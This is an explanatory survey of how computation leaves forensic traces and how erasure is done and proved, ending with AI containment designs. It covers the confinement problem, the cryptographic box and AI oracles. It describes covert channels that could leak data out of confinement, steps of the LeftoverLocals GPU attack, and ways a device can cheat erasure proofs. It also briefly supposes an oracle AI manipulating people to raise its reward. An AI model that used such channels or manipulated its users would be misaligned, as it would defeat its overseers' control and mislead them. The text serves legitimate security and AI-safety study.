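In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Machine*, Dunn, Lee and colleagues (2012) looked for such copies on a Linux computer that already had a security patch to clear memory when a program releases it. The patch did not clear memory that belongs to the system itself and stays in use.

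The display server, which draws the windows on the screen, still held full pictures of a PDF, a web page and a remote login session after the programs showing them had closed. A graphics driver kept similar pictures for hours if the machine sat idle. The sound server kept up to six seconds of a Skype call.

Programs run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one (the host), still left traces in the host's memory. Researchers browsed the web in private mode inside a virtual machine, shut it down, and found complete network packets, including addresses, in the host's memory. They also ran the office program LibreOffice in a virtual machine on a host that did not have it installed. Afterwards, the host's memory contained names from a LibreOffice library, which was enough to show that LibreOffice had run.

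### Lacuna

The team then built Lacuna, a modified Linux system that runs programs in "private sessions", each with its own virtual machine. A session's data travel to the screen, speakers and network through *ephemeral channels*, which either encrypt the data with a temporary key or bypass the host's software. When the session ends, Lacuna overwrites the virtual machine's memory with zeros and destroys the keys, so any encrypted copies left in the host become unreadable.

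| Part of the system | Where data can remain | What Lacuna does |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Display server and graphics driver | Encrypts each picture until it is inside the graphics processor |
| Sound | Sound server | Encrypts the sound until a small mixer writes it to the sound card's buffer |
| Network | Packet buffers | Encrypts whole packets between the virtual machine and the network card's driver, or gives the session its own virtual card |
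| Keyboard and mouse | Input buffers | Encrypts the input, or gives the session direct control of the USB hardware |
| Swap (memory the system moves to disk when it runs short) | Disk | Encrypts each session's pages with a separate key |
| Files | Disk and the host's cached copies | Encrypts all changes to the virtual disk and clears the cache |

Some software still has to handle the unencrypted data, but it is about 1,000 lines of code instead of millions, few enough for a person to check for leaks.

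Dunn and colleagues call their goal *forensic deniability*. An attacker who seizes the computer after the session, controls it completely and can threaten the user should still do no better than guessing on any question about the session, such as whether the user watched a particular video. The user must not be able to recover anything either, since an attacker could force them to. Lacuna therefore saves nothing from one session to the next, not even software updates, unless the user deliberately exports a file.

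The two exceptions are that the attacker may learn that a private session took place and which devices it used. Lacuna is therefore not designed to pass the run-or-idle test. D should be close to 0 between two sessions that run different programs but use the same devices, but it can be 1 between a private session and an idle machine.

### How well it worked

To test Lacuna, the team planted 8-byte markers in the display, sound, USB, network and swap systems, closed the session and searched the computer's memory. They found the markers only when the session had run without Lacuna.

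Dunn and colleagues say that this doesn't prove forensic deniability. A search finds only the forms of a marker that the searcher thinks to look for, and the display software had altered the markers by inserting a zero after every third byte. The display test also compared two graphics drivers, because Lacuna needs the manufacturer's own driver. With that driver, the markers from the virtual machine disappeared even without Lacuna's encryption, and the team could not work out why, so the display result is weaker evidence than the others.

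The overhead was modest for one session. Processor use rose from 32% to 50% for watching a video, from 26% to 46% for browsing and from 8% to 21% for writing a document, and none of these tasks took noticeably longer. Closing a virtual machine with 2 gigabytes of memory took 2.5 seconds instead of 2.1. Eight sessions at once overloaded the processor, and a task that took 192 seconds in ordinary virtual machines took 277.

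Lacuna does not hide the operating system's running totals. Linux counts the bytes passing through the network card and the signals from the keyboard since the computer started. A low count can rule out some activities. For example, a machine that has received only a few megabytes has not streamed a film. Dunn and colleagues think a high count reveals little because it includes everything since startup, but an inspector who noted the count before the session could subtract it from the later one.

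### Language models and software containers

Some people run language models on their own computers because they expect this to be more private than using an online service. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined three popular programs for running models this way. Murtuza gave each program ten prompts on Windows and on Linux, shut the machine down normally, and then searched the disk.

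LM Studio had saved every prompt and response, with times. Ollama's history file contained every prompt typed at its command line, but not the responses or any prompts from other programs. With llama.cpp, the system's command history contained the prompt if it was part of the command that started the program. If the user typed the prompt into a running session, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk.

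Deleting LM Studio's conversations may not remove every trace of its use. LM Studio keeps text from documents the user has asked about, and this text can remain after the user deletes the documents. It also keeps a separate record of requests from other programs, which does not appear in the chat window. Windows Prefetch files can show that a program ran even if the program's own logs are gone.

Prompts also stay in working memory while the model's server keeps running. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which one server process handled twelve users' sessions, one after another. A copy of the process's memory taken at the end still contained readable prompts from earlier users.

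Online services often run programs in software containers, isolated packages that share the host's operating system and that an operator can delete in seconds. Deleting a container also deletes its log, but another program may already have copied the log elsewhere. *Source-Bounded Exact Recovery over Docker's Logs API* (2026) tested this with 5,000 log entries and two log-copying programs. In each of ten trials, the container was deleted at a random point during the copying. Both programs kept exactly the entries they had copied by then, and neither could recover the rest.

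Whether a record survives can therefore depend on whether someone copies it before it is deleted. Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of software containers, keeps its record of events for one hour by default, according to *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (2026). When a container keeps restarting, the record of how it last stopped survives for only about 90 seconds in practice, because each restart replaces it. Investigators have responded with tools that copy data sooner. *CUSTOS* (2026) lists several that save a container's memory before anyone can destroy it, including one that takes snapshots at regular intervals after a security alert.

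Ordinary deletion sometimes works better than people expect. In an experiment in *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026), two standard recovery tools failed to recover a program deleted from a small Linux disk image. The file system had erased the pointers to the file's data, so one tool returned zero bytes, and the other did not recognize what was left. The experiment tested only one file, though, and an inspector with a copy of the program could search the raw disk for pieces of it.

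### Layouts that reveal their past

A gap in a list can reveal that an entry was deleted, and documents can hold similar clues about their past. Older versions of Microsoft Word had an option called Fast Save, which added a log of edits to the end of a document instead of rewriting it. Anyone who received the document could recover earlier versions from the log. Bender, Berry and colleagues (2016) put the share of online Word documents with Fast Save data at 10% to 30% in *Anti-Persistence on Persistent Storage*.

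History-independent data structures avoid such clues. *Anti-persistence* (Naor and Teague, 2001) presents a history-independent version of the hash table, one of the most common ways to store data. A hash table uses a formula to give each entry a home slot, so a program can find it without searching the whole table. If that slot is taken, the simplest rule is to put the new entry in the next free slot.

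Suppose A and B both have slot 2 as their home. If a program inserts A and then B, A goes in slot 2 and B in slot 3. If it inserts B first, their positions are swapped. An inspector who knows the rule can tell which came first, so D between the two histories is 1. The table shows what happens with a third entry, C, whose home is slot 3.

| Order of insertion | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
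| A, B, C | A | B | C |
| B, A, C | B | A | C |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | A | C | B |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | B | C | A |

*History-Independent Concurrent Hash Tables* (Attiya, Bender and colleagues, 2025) uses Robin Hood hashing, which replaces "first come, first served" with a fixed order of priority. When two entries compete for a slot, the one farther from its home slot gets it, and the other moves on to the next slot. Ties also need a fixed rule, which here is alphabetical order.

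With the order C, B, A, the insertions now go as follows:

1. C goes to its home, slot 3, and B goes to its home, slot 2.
2. A arrives at slot 2. Both A and B are at home there, so A wins the tie and B moves on.
3. At slot 3, B is one slot from home and C is at home. B wins, and C moves to slot 4.

The result is A, B, C, and the other five orders give the same result.

Under the simple rule, a program can't delete A by just emptying slot 2, because a later search for B would start there, find nothing and stop. Many tables leave a marker, called a tombstone, to show that the slot once held an entry. In the Robin Hood table, each following entry moves back one slot if that brings it closer to home. B moves to slot 2 and C to slot 3, where they would be if A had never been in the table.

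This result is harder to get when several processes change the table at once. Programmers usually coordinate such processes with time stamps or process numbers, which also record history. Attiya and colleagues avoid them by storing in each cell its own entry, a copy of the next cell's entry and two extra bits. They also prove that some extra information is unavoidable. If every search must finish whatever the other processes do, a table with as many cells as entries cannot store only one entry per cell. Their guarantee applies only when no insertion or deletion is in progress, so someone who inspects the machine during an update may learn something.

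A history-independent table shows its current contents but not the operations that produced them. To leave no trace in the table, a program must also delete everything it added and restore everything it changed.

### Leftovers in graphics memory

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lacuna clears a GPU by reserving all its available memory and filling it with zeros, which took 0.17 seconds for 1.5 gigabytes. But GPUs also contain small, fast working areas called local memory, and overwriting only the main memory does not clear them.

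Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that many GPUs do not clear local memory between programs. Anyone able to run code on the same GPU can use a routine of fewer than ten lines to read what the last program left there. On the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each reading yields about 5.5 megabytes, which adds up to 181 megabytes for each question the victim asks a language model with 7 billion parameters.

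Sorensen and Khlaaf used the leftovers to reconstruct another user's conversation:

1. The attacker reads local memory repeatedly and works out from its contents which model the victim is running. The model must be one that the attacker can download.
2. The attacker looks for the input to the model's final layer, which is small enough to fit in local memory.
3. The attacker already has the final layer's weights from the public copy of the model, so they can repeat its calculation and obtain the model's response.

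The attack depends on reading the memory many times during the conversation, since each new GPU routine can overwrite the data left by the previous one. An inspector who arrives after the program has finished can read at most 5.5 megabytes on this card, the memory's full capacity. If nobody has used the GPU since, that is still far more than is needed to show that something ran.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. Nvidia and Arm said their devices were not affected, although earlier research had found similar leaks on Nvidia hardware. By February 2024 Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still appeared vulnerable. Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices, and Imagination had issued a fix to its customers.

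AMD's fix is a new operating mode that runs one process at a time on the GPU and clears registers between processes. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing the mode in May 2024, but as of July 2025 some consumer drivers were not due until that October. The mode is off by default, so operators who rely on it need to check that it is on. AMD expects it to slow machines where several processes would otherwise share the GPU.

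### Records that software cannot clear

Lacuna can clear a device's memory only through commands the device supports. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that a graphics or network card could keep a hidden log that Lacuna would never erase.

Solid-state drives count the hours they have been on and the total data written to them, and owners can read both counts to judge wear. On drives that follow the NVMe standard, the second counter goes up by one for every 512,000 bytes written. A program that writes 10 gigabytes raises it by about 19,500, and overwriting those data later raises it further.

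Overwriting a one-terabyte drive every night doesn't hide the program's writes. The drive's write counter rises by about 1.95 million on an idle day and 1.97 million on a day when the program runs. To hide the difference, the operator would have to write an extra 10 gigabytes of useless data on idle days or run the program entirely in working memory.

Other records are outside the computer. A website may log the user's visit, and a router may store the addresses that the computer contacted. Lacuna does not try to protect against either. An electricity meter records the power that the computer uses, although other appliances may obscure it. Suppose a program uses an extra 100 watts and the meter records the building's consumption every half hour, so the program adds 50 watt-hours to each reading. If the rest of the building's consumption varies with a standard deviation of 100 watt-hours,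 an inspector with one reading can guess whether the program ran with 60% accuracy. With sixteen readings, taken over eight hours, the accuracy rises to 84% if the variations are independent. If the computer has its own meter, one reading may be enough.

Changing currents also give off radio waves and can make parts of a power supply hum. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks and Covert Communication on FPGAs*, a survey, lists electromagnetic emission, power consumption and temperature as physical channels through which FPGAs leak information. Unlike a counter or a log, radio waves and sound are soon out of reach, so an inspector who arrives after the run can use them only if an instrument recorded them at the time. A phone left recording on the same desk might be enough. The operator can reduce the risk with a metal enclosure and sound insulation, but has to install them before the run.

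### Heat that the next customer can read

Heat lingers longer than sound, and one cloud customer can detect heat left by another. Tian and Szefer (2019) showed this in *Temporal Thermal Covert Channels in Cloud FPGAs*, with only network access to FPGAs in Microsoft-designed servers at the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The heater consisted of many small loops of three inverters each. A loop with an odd number of inverters never settles on a value, so it keeps switching and producing heat. A similar loop can serve as a thermometer, because inverters slow down as they warm and the loop then completes fewer cycles in a fixed time.

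| Share of the chip's logic used by the heater | Time to reach a steady reading | Time to cool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 12.1% | 120 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 24.2% | 240 seconds | 180 seconds |

The first customer either ran the largest heater, to send a 1, or left the chip cool, to send a 0, and then gave up the chip. After a pause, the second customer loaded the thermometer onto the same chip. In tests with eight chips, the second customer read every bit correctly after pauses of up to 120 seconds. Tian and Szefer estimate that error-correcting codes, which can work at error rates of up to 30%, would allow pauses of 160 seconds or more. As the pause approached the full cooling time, the error rate approached 100%.

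Tian and Szefer's formula for the channel's capacity counts only one kind of error, a heated chip that seems cool, so an error rate of 100% is no worse than guessing. This makes the experiment a small run-or-idle test. With no errors, D is 1. If an inspector misread 30% of heated chips but no cool ones, D would be 0.7 and the inspector would be right 85% of the time.

Tian and Szefer calculate that two cooperating customers could pass on a 128-bit key this way in under seven minutes, using 128 chips at once and leaving a two-minute pause between one customer's turn and the other's. This would cost about $23 at Amazon's 2018 prices.

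An ordinary program is harder to detect from its heat. Tian and Szefer designed their heater to get hot, and the second customer knew which chips to check and when. A typical program's circuits switch less often, though they may fill more of the chip. The heat also reveals little about what the program did. It spread across the chip so quickly that the second customer could not tell which part had been warm, so each chip could carry only one bit.

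The cloud company can remove this trace by leaving each chip idle for about ten minutes between customers. Heating or cooling every chip to the same temperature before handing it over is faster but uses more energy. Neither method removes the transistor imprint, which can take days to fade.

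## How is erasure done and proved in practice?

When companies and government agencies wipe machines, as they do every day, they consider how hard it would be for someone to recover the data and don't try to remove every trace. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this guideline, SP 800-88 Revision 2, in September 2025 to replace a 2014 version.

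The definition assumes a practical inspector who wants to recover data, not one who only wants to know whether a program ran.

### Clear, purge and destroy

| Method | Whom it must defeat | Typical techniques | Is the device still usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone using the device's normal interface | Overwriting, factory reset | Yes |
| Purge | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Special commands that overwrite the whole drive, erase every block or destroy an encryption key | Usually |
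| Destroy | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Melting, burning, dissolving in acid | No |

Clearing reaches only the storage that a user can address. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, of which the user can address only 900. Overwriting the 900 can leave old data in the other 124, which is 12% of the drive. On a basic phone, a factory reset may only delete the pointers to the files. This still counts as clearing if the files can't be recovered through the phone's own interface.

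The 2014 version listed techniques for each kind of device. The new version mostly refers readers to IEEE 2883, an industry standard that engineers can update as storage changes. The new version also ends the practice of overwriting a disk many times, sometimes as many as 39. This change agrees with the microscope tests on overwritten disks.

According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, the final text recommends purging over clearing wherever possible and no longer accepts degaussing as a way to destroy a drive. A degausser exposes a disk to a strong magnetic field, but some newer disks resist the fields that existing degaussers produce, and flash memory isn't magnetic. Shredding is now suitable only for the least sensitive data, because drives store data so densely. At one terabit per square inch, roughly the density of a modern hard disk, a fragment one millimetre square holds nearly 200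 megabytes.

### Checking a wipe

The guideline distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether the technique finished without errors, from *validation*, which checks whether it removed the data. A degausser can complete its cycle on a solid-state drive and leave every file intact, so the wipe passes verification but fails validation.

Neither check normally involves looking for leftover data. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to read back a sample of the drive unless the organization requires it. Such a sample would prove little anyway, because reading a random 10% of a drive gives only about a 10% chance of finding one small leftover file, and the normal interface gives no access to the spare storage. Confidence in a purge therefore depends mostly on trusting the manufacturer, and Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that users may find it difficult or impossible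 to know what a drive's sanitize command does.

The person responsible then completes a certificate with the drive's serial number, the method and tool, the date, the place and a signature. For the run-or-idle test, this certificate is a new trace outside the container. The drive itself can also hold traces of the wipe. Chandramouli and Hibbard say people often wrongly expect a sanitized drive to resemble a factory-fresh one, and in their sample description of a drive, the logs remain after the wipe. Wiping on a fixed schedule, whether or not the computation ran, would make the certificates uninformative, but the logs could still differ.

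### Destroying the key instead of the data

A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with an internal key. To sanitize a terabyte, the operator can destroy this key, which is typically 256 bits long, and leave the 8 trillion encrypted bits in place. This method, called cryptographic erasure, takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting the drive takes hours. It also makes encrypted copies unreadable when the operator can't reach them or doesn't know about them, such as those in spare blocks and backups. Cloud customers have no access to the physical drives, so cryptographic erasure may be their only way to purge data. If the drive uses a separate key for each customer, the operator can erase one customer's data and keep the rest.

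The drive must have encrypted the data from the start. If the owner switched encryption on later, unencrypted copies may survive in old blocks. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on the method in that case, or if nobody knows what the drive held before.

Every copy of the key must be erased, but organizations often back up keys or deposit them with a third party, and encryption software tends to keep them in ordinary files. The drive's key storage also needs proper sanitization, since a flash drive can keep outdated copies of a key, as it can of a file. The drive's own report may not prove that the key is gone. In the draft's sample description, a drive that finds a defect where it stores a key tries to rewrite that location, then continues and reports success if everything else worked.

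Finally, both the key and the cipher must be strong, because an attacker will choose the easier target. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. But if a faulty random-number generator can produce only 2⁴⁰ different keys, a computer that tries a billion per second can try them all in 18 minutes.

Cryptographic erasure hides the data without removing it, so an inspector with unlimited time could recover it by trying every key. An inspector with limited time would see only random-looking bits, but those bits would still be a clue to a past run unless an idle drive would look the same.

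### If the cipher fails later

Future advances in cryptography are a risk if an operator destroys only the key instead of overwriting the drive, because anyone can store the encrypted data and wait until it can be decrypted. Connolly reports that the final guideline cautions about this risk for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, and mentions quantum computers.

AI systems have also started to find weaknesses in ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened form of AES-128, a member of the cipher family that most encrypted drives use. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and the attack works on a 7-round version but does not break full AES. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing. A terabyte drive holds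 only about 2³⁶ blocks.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They recommend moving faster to the post-quantum standards, which these weaknesses do not affect. Those standards replace methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, while drives normally encrypt data with AES, a different kind of cipher. But the companies did not name any algorithm, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether a particular disk cipher is safe.

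An operator can reduce the risk by first destroying the key, which protects the data immediately, and then erasing every block, which removes most of what a future codebreaker would need.

### Making a device prove that it has erased its memory

A device under an attacker's control can report a successful wipe without performing one. In a *proof of secure erasure*, a second computer, the verifier, checks by making the device fill its memory with something else. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) credits Perito and Tsudik with the first software method of this kind, in 2010. The simplest version goes as follows:

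1. The verifier generates a random string exactly as long as the device's writable memory.
2. It sends the string, and the device writes it over everything it holds. (The program that handles the exchange sits in read-only memory.)
3. Once the whole string has arrived, the device sends it back.
4. The verifier compares the two strings.

The order matters. If the device could reply before the string had finished arriving, it could return each piece immediately and store almost nothing.

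If the memory holds N bits and the device secretly keeps s bits of old data, it has N − s bits left for the string. It can then be in only 2ᴺ⁻ˢ states when it replies, and each state leads to one reply, or to one best guess. So the device can answer correctly for at most 2ᴺ⁻ˢ of the 2ᴺ possible strings, which gives it a chance of success of at most 2⁻ˢ.

| Old data kept | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
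| 1 bit | 50% |
| 1 byte | 0.4% |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million |
| 1 kilobyte | About 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁰ |

A device has almost no chance of hiding a program this way, but it could hide a single bit half the time. Ten exchanges with fresh strings reduce the chance of hiding that bit to about one in a thousand.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines an exchange as secure if, whenever it succeeds, the verifier and the device at some moment hold the same value, and that value is as large as the device's writable memory. At that moment the zeros and ones in the memory carry nothing from the past, but the definition doesn't cover the transistor imprint.

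Sending a terabyte over a gigabit-per-second link takes over two hours in each direction. In 2011 Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs replaced the long string with a short random number, which the device must expand into a table that fills its memory. The entries depend on one another, so a device that throws some away has to keep recomputing them, like a player with too few pebbles. The security proof for this kind of method treats the function that produces the entries as an ideal source of random answers.

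### Hidden memory and outside help

These proofs all depend on the verifier knowing how much memory the device has. If the verifier knows about one gigabyte of memory but not about another ten megabytes, the device can keep a ten-megabyte program there and pass every time. On the 1,024-gigabyte drive, a verifier who believed the advertised capacity would leave 124 gigabytes unchecked. No exchange of messages can rule out extra memory, so someone has to inspect the hardware or trust its maker.

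A device can also cheat by forwarding the random string to another computer, keeping its own memory unchanged, and fetching the string when it is time to reply. Until 2019, designers of software methods ruled this out by assuming that the device could communicate only with the verifier. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption is stronger than necessary. It gives three methods that remain secure against a device with outside help, as long as the device's link to the other computer is relatively slow.

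A verifier can exploit a slow link by asking for randomly chosen pieces of the string and timing the answers. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a device that must answer within a microsecond can't fetch data from more than 150 metres away. Smaller gaps in what the device has stored take more questions to detect. A device missing 10% of the string will answer 100 questions correctly only about once in 37,000 attempts. A device missing 0.1% will pass the same test about 90% of the time, and the verifier needs about 4,600 questions to catch it with 99% probability.

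Even a perfect proof covers only the memory of one device from the moment of the exchange. If the data were sent to another device the day before, they still exist after the first device's memory is erased. Nobody can rule this out for ordinary data, because a copy is identical to the original. A person with two copies can do whatever the verifier asks with one and keep the other.

### Deletion that rules out a copy

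An unknown quantum state can't be copied. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, used this to design an encrypted message that its recipient can provably delete. They compare deletion to returning a locked safe unopened. A recipient who returns the safe without ever having had the key can no longer read the contents, even if someone publishes the key later.

The method stores a bit in a qubit in one of two ways. The sender prepares the qubit either as 0 or 1, or as one of the superpositions 0 + 1 and 0 − 1. One measurement distinguishes 0 from 1, and a different one distinguishes the two superpositions. Using the wrong measurement gives a random answer and destroys the stored bit.

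1. The sender prepares a long row of qubits. Some, at secret positions, hold random bits as 0 or 1, and these bits serve to encrypt the message. The rest are superpositions and serve as checks.
2. The sender transmits the qubits and the encrypted message, but keeps the list of positions, which is part of the key.
3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit for the superpositions and returns the results. These are the deletion certificate.
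4. The sender looks at the check positions and accepts the certificate if nearly all the results there are right.

The table shows four such qubits.

| State of the qubit | Result if the recipient deletes | Result if the recipient tries to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (message) | Random | 0 |
| 0 + 1 (check) | 0 + 1 | Random |
| 0 − 1 (check) | 0 − 1 | Random |
| 1 (message) | Random | 1 |

The recipient doesn't know which qubits are checks, so can't delete those and read only the rest. Suppose half are checks, and the recipient reads 40 qubits and then guesses the results the sender wants for them. Each guess has a one-in-four chance of exposing the cheat, since the qubit must be a check and the guess must be wrong. With ideal equipment and a sender who accepts no errors, the recipient escapes detection about once in 100,000 attempts.

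Real equipment makes errors, so the sender has to tolerate a few, and a recipient could therefore read a few qubits without being detected. To prevent this from revealing much, the sender makes each bit of the encryption depend on many message qubits, so a recipient who knows only a few of them learns almost nothing.

The message bits still exist after the deletion. When the recipient measures a qubit that holds 0 or 1, the difference between the two passes into a correlation among all the records of the result, as with the states 00 + 11 and 00 − 11. The certificate gives the sender one of those records, and the recipient can't reverse the measurement without that record, whatever equipment they own.

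### What certified deletion can be used for

Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs equipment only for preparing and measuring single qubits. They describe it as feasible with current technology and robust against device noise. But the recipient has to store the qubits undisturbed until the choice between reading and deleting is made.

*Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) points out that the original scheme also needs a fresh secret key for every message, at least as long as the message. A terabyte of data would need more than a terabyte of key. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) presents versions with public keys, which anyone can use to encrypt many messages, and versions in which the two sides exchange only ordinary data and the recipient prepares the quantum states. These versions rely on unproved assumptions about which problems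 are hard to compute.

Some later schemes offer *certified everlasting security*. Their cipher has to resist attack only until the recipient produces a valid certificate, after which even unlimited computing power can't recover the message. This is an advantage over cryptographic erasure, whose cipher must hold for as long as the data matter.

Certified deletion protects a message that the recipient has stored but not read. If a container decrypts its data to run a program on them, the data become ordinary bits that it can copy, and a later certificate does not prove that those copies were deleted. To keep the guarantee, the container would have to compute on the data without decrypting them.

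### When inspectors want the traces to survive

Some owners are not free to wipe their machines. Under the Federal Records Act, US agencies must follow set procedures before destroying federal records, so Chandramouli and Hibbard advise them to consult records officials first. Inspectors enforcing an agreement on AI would also need records to be preserved, because otherwise a company or government could train a forbidden model and erase the evidence.

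Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to keep that evidence in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla is the name of a language model.) The aim is to give governments high confidence that nobody has used large numbers of specialized AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The plan has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
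- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced the weights in the snapshots.
- Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked ones.

The snapshots let inspectors find a large training run without examining every chip. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, and a forbidden run used 1,000 of them and left a snapshot on each. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. The calculation fails if the developer can hide those chips, so the plan also covers the supply chain.

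Inspectors can't tell from a snapshot alone how the developer trained the model. The developer could keep checkpoints of the weights and the data used between them. Inspectors would then pick a few checkpoints, repeat the training from each one and check whether they reach the next. They would have to accept small differences, since chips can round numbers differently from run to run.

Proofs of secure erasure could also help these inspectors. A chip that must fill all its spare memory with random data has no room for an undeclared model, though the same doubts about hidden memory and outside help apply.

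A developer who controls the chips can use any sanitization method, and could also try to replace the software that takes the snapshots. The inspectors' best protection is to make a missing record an offence in itself. If the rules require every registered chip to hold an unbroken series of snapshots, a developer who erases snapshots removes the details of the forbidden run but leaves a gap that inspectors can see.

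## Can an AI system be contained by running it and wiping it?

Several proposals for using a powerful AI safely depend on erasing something or keeping it sealed. They differ in what must leave no trace and in who might find one.

| Design | What must leave no trace | Who must not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Confined program | The data a customer gives it | The program's owner |
| Cryptographic box | Everything the AI does except one approved output | Anyone without the key |
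| Counterfactual oracle | Some of the AI's answers, until events show whether they were right | Anyone who could affect those events |
| Low-impact AI | The fact that someone switched the AI on | An observer who sees only large-scale facts about the world |

Only the low-impact AI has to pass something like the run-or-idle test, and its inspector is much weaker than the whole-world one.

### The confinement problem

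*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns, and who wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to that person. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

Wiping solves part of it. A program with a memory could keep the data and hand them over the next time its owner ran it, so Lampson requires a confined program to be "memoryless", keeping nothing from one use to the next. But a wipe comes after the run, and data can leave during it. Lampson sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

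- Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read.
- Legitimate channels carry information that the program is supposed to send, such as a bill.
- Covert channels are side effects that nobody meant as communication, such as how much the program slows down the rest of the computer.

Lampson pointed out that a covert channel can carry data reliably however faint its effect, as long as it isn't zero. Suppose an observer reads each one-bit signal correctly 51% of the time. Each reading conveys about 0.0003 bits, so a 256-bit key takes nearly 900,000 readings, or about 15 minutes at 1,000 readings a second.

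A program that never called any other program, including the operating system, could leak nothing, but Lampson thought this restriction impractical. He proposed "masking" instead. The customer decides in advance what the program will put into each legitimate or covert channel, and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding useless disk accesses. The bill is one such channel, and the customer can work it out beforehand from a published price list. Like a nightly wipe, masking works because the signal is the same whatever the program computes.

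Masking can greatly reduce performance. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but that closing covert ones seems to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much data the covert channels can carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

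Lampson's customer receives the program's full answer and worries only about what the program's owner learns. If the program is an AI that might mislead its users, the answer becomes the main danger.

### Running an AI under encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed a "cryptographic box", in which an AI runs under encryption and people can read only output that has passed an automatic check. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a later plan, describes his aim as extracting a friendly AI from an unfriendly one.

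The box relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy example, someone encrypts 5 and 7 by adding the secret numbers 100 and 200. A computer given only 105 and 207 can add them to get 312. Anyone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their sum, 300, to get 12. This cipher allows only addition. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, and the two operations together are enough for any computation.

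1. The operator encrypts the AI and its data and runs them on a machine that doesn't hold the secret key.
2. The AI produces an output, which is also encrypted.
3. A checking program, running under the same encryption, tests the output. The operator decrypts only the verdict, which is a single bit.
4. If the output passes, the operator can use it. Otherwise, nobody ever reads it.

Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish this run from an encrypted run of a harmless program of the same length. If they could, they would have broken the encryption. The same argument covers physical traces. The machine's heat, radio waves and transistor imprint depend on encrypted data, so they may show that it ran and for how long, but not what the AI did. Faint residues are a serious risk only on the machine that holds the key. (As with cryptographic erasure, the protection lasts only as long as the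 cipher does.)

The check limits the AI's influence without removing it. If 1,024 different answers would pass, the AI's choice among them can convey up to 10 bits. The box is therefore best suited to problems with a single correct answer that a program can verify. A program to verify whether an AI is friendly would be far harder to write.

The box would also be extremely slow. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the small language model Llama3-8B an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or short pieces of text. On one Nvidia B200 processor, the model took 241 seconds to produce the first token of its reply, compared with 0.02 seconds without encryption. At that slowdown of about 12,000 times, an hour's work would take 500 days. *WHET* (2026) reports a slowdown of more than 30,000 times for one kind of image-recognition network on ordinary processors. Encrypted computation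 is slow partly because an encrypted value can be multiplied only a limited number of times before the computer has to refresh it, which takes a lot of computation. The Llama3-8B run needed 5,890 refreshes.

The gap is closing quickly. On eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, Jayashankar and colleagues completed the same task in 62 seconds, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026) completed it in 25.3 seconds. *TurboFHE*, the 2026 paper, reports a fastest time of 21.6 seconds, on eight processors of another type.

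However, these systems solve an easier problem than Christiano's. They encrypt the user's prompt but not the model's weights, and Jayashankar and colleagues do not try to hide the length of the prompt or the reply. In Christiano's box, the AI itself has to be encrypted. Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes an extra step that isn't needed when one of them is known, so the box would probably be slower than these figures suggest.

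### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume its container is perfect and ask what could still go wrong. If the oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its answer, it can increase its reward by choosing an answer that influences them. For example, it might make a prediction that comes true only because people believed it.

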